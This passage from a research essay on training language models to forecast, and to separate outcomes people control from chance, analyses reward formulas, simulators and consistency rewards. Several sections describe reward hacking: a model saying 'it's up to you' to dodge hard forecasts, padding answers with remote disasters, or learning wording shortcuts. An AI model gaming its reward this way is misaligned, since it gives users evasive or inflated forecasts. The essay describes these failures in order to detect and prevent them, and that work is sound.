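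The paper's formula calculates the forecast that this training favours by dividing each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards when that outcome occurs, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. Before rescaling, the results are 0.2 ÷ 0.16 = 1.25 for a postponement and 0.8 ÷ 0.04 = 20 for no postponement. The training therefore favours a forecast of 1.25 ÷ 21.25, or about 6%, for a postponement, when the true probability is 20%.

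As the model's forecasts fall, the favoured forecast falls too, so training keeps pushing towards 0%. In a two-forecast example like this, training pushes the forecast for any event with a chance below 50% towards 0%, and for any event above 50% towards 100%. Maya's 55% would move towards 100%, and the model would no longer distinguish a 1-in-1,000 flood from an impossible one.

The formula describes very large groups at one moment in training, and with other patterns of forecasts the division can make a model less confident instead. In the paper's experiments, the division made the model overconfident. With the Brier score as the reward, the final score was worse with the division (0.763) than without it (0.673). Unusable answers accounted for some of that gap, but the division still did worse when the researchers compared only valid forecasts. The share of correct top answers didn't differ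 significantly, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the problem. Turtel and colleagues also leave out the division.

### What outcomes can't teach

Suppose two schools have identical records. At each, 80% of the students who study pass, and 40% of the others do. At the first school, studying causes the whole difference. At the second, studying has no effect, and diligent students are more likely both to study and to pass.

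A forecast gets the same reward at both schools, so training on their results can't teach a model to tell the schools apart. But Maya should study at the first school and doesn't need to at the second. The model may have read enough about exams in pretraining to guess which school is which, but a right guess gets no more reward than a wrong one. If a coin flip had decided who studied, the results would be enough to teach the model the difference.

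It is similarly hard to train a model to tell a remote possibility from an impossibility. Suppose one exam hall is on a hill and can't flood, and another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of flooding on any exam day. In 1,000 exams at the second hall, there is a 37% chance of no flood. If none occurs, the two halls have identical records, and a model that predicts 0% for both gets the best score. Even over many more exams, predicting 0% instead of 0.1% for the second hall adds only one millionth to the expected Brier score, which is probably too little to affect training.

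### Replaying the world with and without an action

A simulator can estimate how likely an outcome is with and without a given action. Developers could run the simulator 1,000 times with the action and 1,000 times without it, starting each run from the same saved world. They could then ask the model for the outcome's probability in each case and reward it for being close to the simulated frequencies. Because this scores predictions for every option, including ones nobody would choose, the model gains nothing by steering people towards a predictable outcome.

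Replays take little compute in a simple world. In the city-building game that Lee and colleagues used, running ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, 100,000 runs would take about three hours and produce about 100 examples of a 1-in-1,000 event.

Lee and colleagues suggest training models in their simulated worlds, but so far they have only tested existing models there. They say it remains to be tested whether skills learned in simulation improve real forecasts. The models' training data probably includes the simulators, so a model could do well by remembering the rules. They suggest withholding some rules to see whether the model can work them out. A training world would also need hidden events that influence decisions, like the shock behind the AI pause.

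Related experiments have trained models on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) used computer code, where changing one input and rerunning the program gives the exact answer. It compared training models to imitate worked answers with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. Reinforcement learning improved the models' answers to similar problems in ordinary language, and larger models gained more. Imitation consistently failed to carry over to those problems.

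That is encouraging because it suggests a model can learn something more general than how to trace code. But the problems had exact answers, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to tell an 80% chance from a 40% one. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) also applies simulators to causal reasoning, so the general idea is not new. Researchers still need to test whether replays with and without an action can teach a model to forecast the effects of real decisions.

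### Causal memory without training

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it a place to store what it learns about causes. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes such a system, built mostly using the existing model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system stores notes on what influences what and under which conditions, and revises them as evidence arrives.

Each piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from a running total for a causal claim. Weak evidence counts 0.5, medium 1 and strong 2. A claim might start at 0.25, gain 2 from two medium pieces of support and lose 0.5 to a weak objection, for a total of 1.75. A standard formula converts this to a probability of 85%. The designers chose these weights, so 85% of such claims won't necessarily be true.

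Wu and Lu tested the forecasting system CauProphet on 24 questions as the news unfolded. Before the questions were settled, its top answer was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a simpler agent. The gap is equivalent to fewer than two questions, and CauProphet started with notes from earlier work. By the day each question was settled, both were right 29.2% of the time.

In a separate test, the system analysed data from three sets of equations with known causes and effects. It had the smallest average error on all three and got the direction of the effect right in all nine attempts. On one set, the simpler agent got the direction wrong every time.

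These results suggest that causal tools help a model estimate effects from data, and perhaps help it forecast. They don't show that it can forecast the effects of a decision, because the forecasting questions had no known effects and the equations weren't forecasts of real events. Testing that would require forecasting questions about real events where the decision's effect is known.

### Paired questions and rewards for consistency

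The paired questions proposed earlier as a test could also serve as training data. In one pair, Maya's chance depends on her studying in the first version and on a paper that the board has already printed in the second. The model would answer each version separately and get a reward only if it said the result was partly up to Maya in the first and not in the second.

The reward shouldn't depend only on the difference between two answers. If the correct probabilities are 80% and 40%, a model that gives 60% and 20% has the right difference, but both numbers are wrong. The pairs used for training also have to be separate from the pairs used for testing.

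A reward for consistency is even easier to set up, since it needs no outcomes. Developers could penalize a model whenever its probabilities break the law of total probability, except where a hidden shock makes that check unsafe. But a model that assigns a 55% chance of passing overall, with studying and without studying would never be penalized, though it misses the whole effect of studying. A consistency reward can therefore only supplement a reward for accuracy.

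None of the experiments above tests either signal for this purpose, though other researchers may have tried something similar. The survey by Xu and colleagues mentions objectives that reward agreement between a model's reasoning and its actions before an outcome is known, which is a different kind of consistency.

### Calling hard questions "up to you"

If developers don't check whether the answer "it's up to you" is correct, a model can learn to use it to avoid forecasting. Suppose that answer always gets a reward of −0.2, while a forecast gets its Brier score with the sign reversed. A calibrated forecast of 55% gets −0.2475 on average, so the model gets more reward by saying "it's up to you", whether or not anyone has a choice. The same is true for every probability between about 28% and 72%, which covers the hardest questions.

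Turtel and colleagues close this loophole by giving the worst possible Brier reward, −1, to any answer without a usable probability. But that would also penalize "It depends on whether she studies", which is true and useful. The multi-field answer avoids both problems if the model must give an overall probability and name who can change it.

To check for this failure, testers can ask the model about outcomes that nobody controls, such as lottery draws, with chances near 5%, 50% and 95%. If the model uses "up to you" most often near 50%, it is using the phrase for outcomes that are hard to predict rather than outcomes that someone controls.

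### Listing remote possibilities to be safe

Training can also teach a model to mention every possible disaster if the scoring penalizes leaving one out but not adding one. Requiring a probability for each event helps only partly. Under the log score, giving 5% to a 0.1% event raises the expected penalty by 0.067 bits, but a long list of irrelevant events with accurate probabilities incurs no such penalty, so training would still need the limit of three events.

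One check is to count how often the listed events happen. If a model lists three events at 2% each in every one of 1,000 answers, about 60 of the 3,000 events should happen. If only three do, its probabilities are 20 times too high. Another check is to ask the paired question, which moves the exam to a hall that can't flood.

Training on outcomes may reduce this problem for events that aren't too rare. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model did. But 27% of the training questions had the answer "yes", so the result doesn't show how well the trained models would estimate the probability of a 1-in-1,000 flood.

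### Learning the wording alone

A model might learn to answer "up to you" when a question contains "study" or "decide", and "merely possible" when it is about a flood. It would then do well on new questions of the same kind without having learned the distinction. Imitation failed in *Executable Counterfactuals*, which is a reason to worry about training on written examples alone, but training with rewards can also teach a shortcut if the shortcut works on every training question.

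The best check is to train on some subjects and test on others, with different verbs. For example, a model trained on exams and city councils could answer questions about a farmer who may or may not irrigate a field, worded without mentioning a choice. The test should also include choices that are no longer open, as in the paired questions.

Testers can also compare the model's modal difference vectors before and after training. If its wording improves but the vectors don't change, the model may have learned only to express a difference it already represented, which would still be useful. The model's claims about itself also need a fresh test, because training a model on a record of its own behaviour can change that behaviour.
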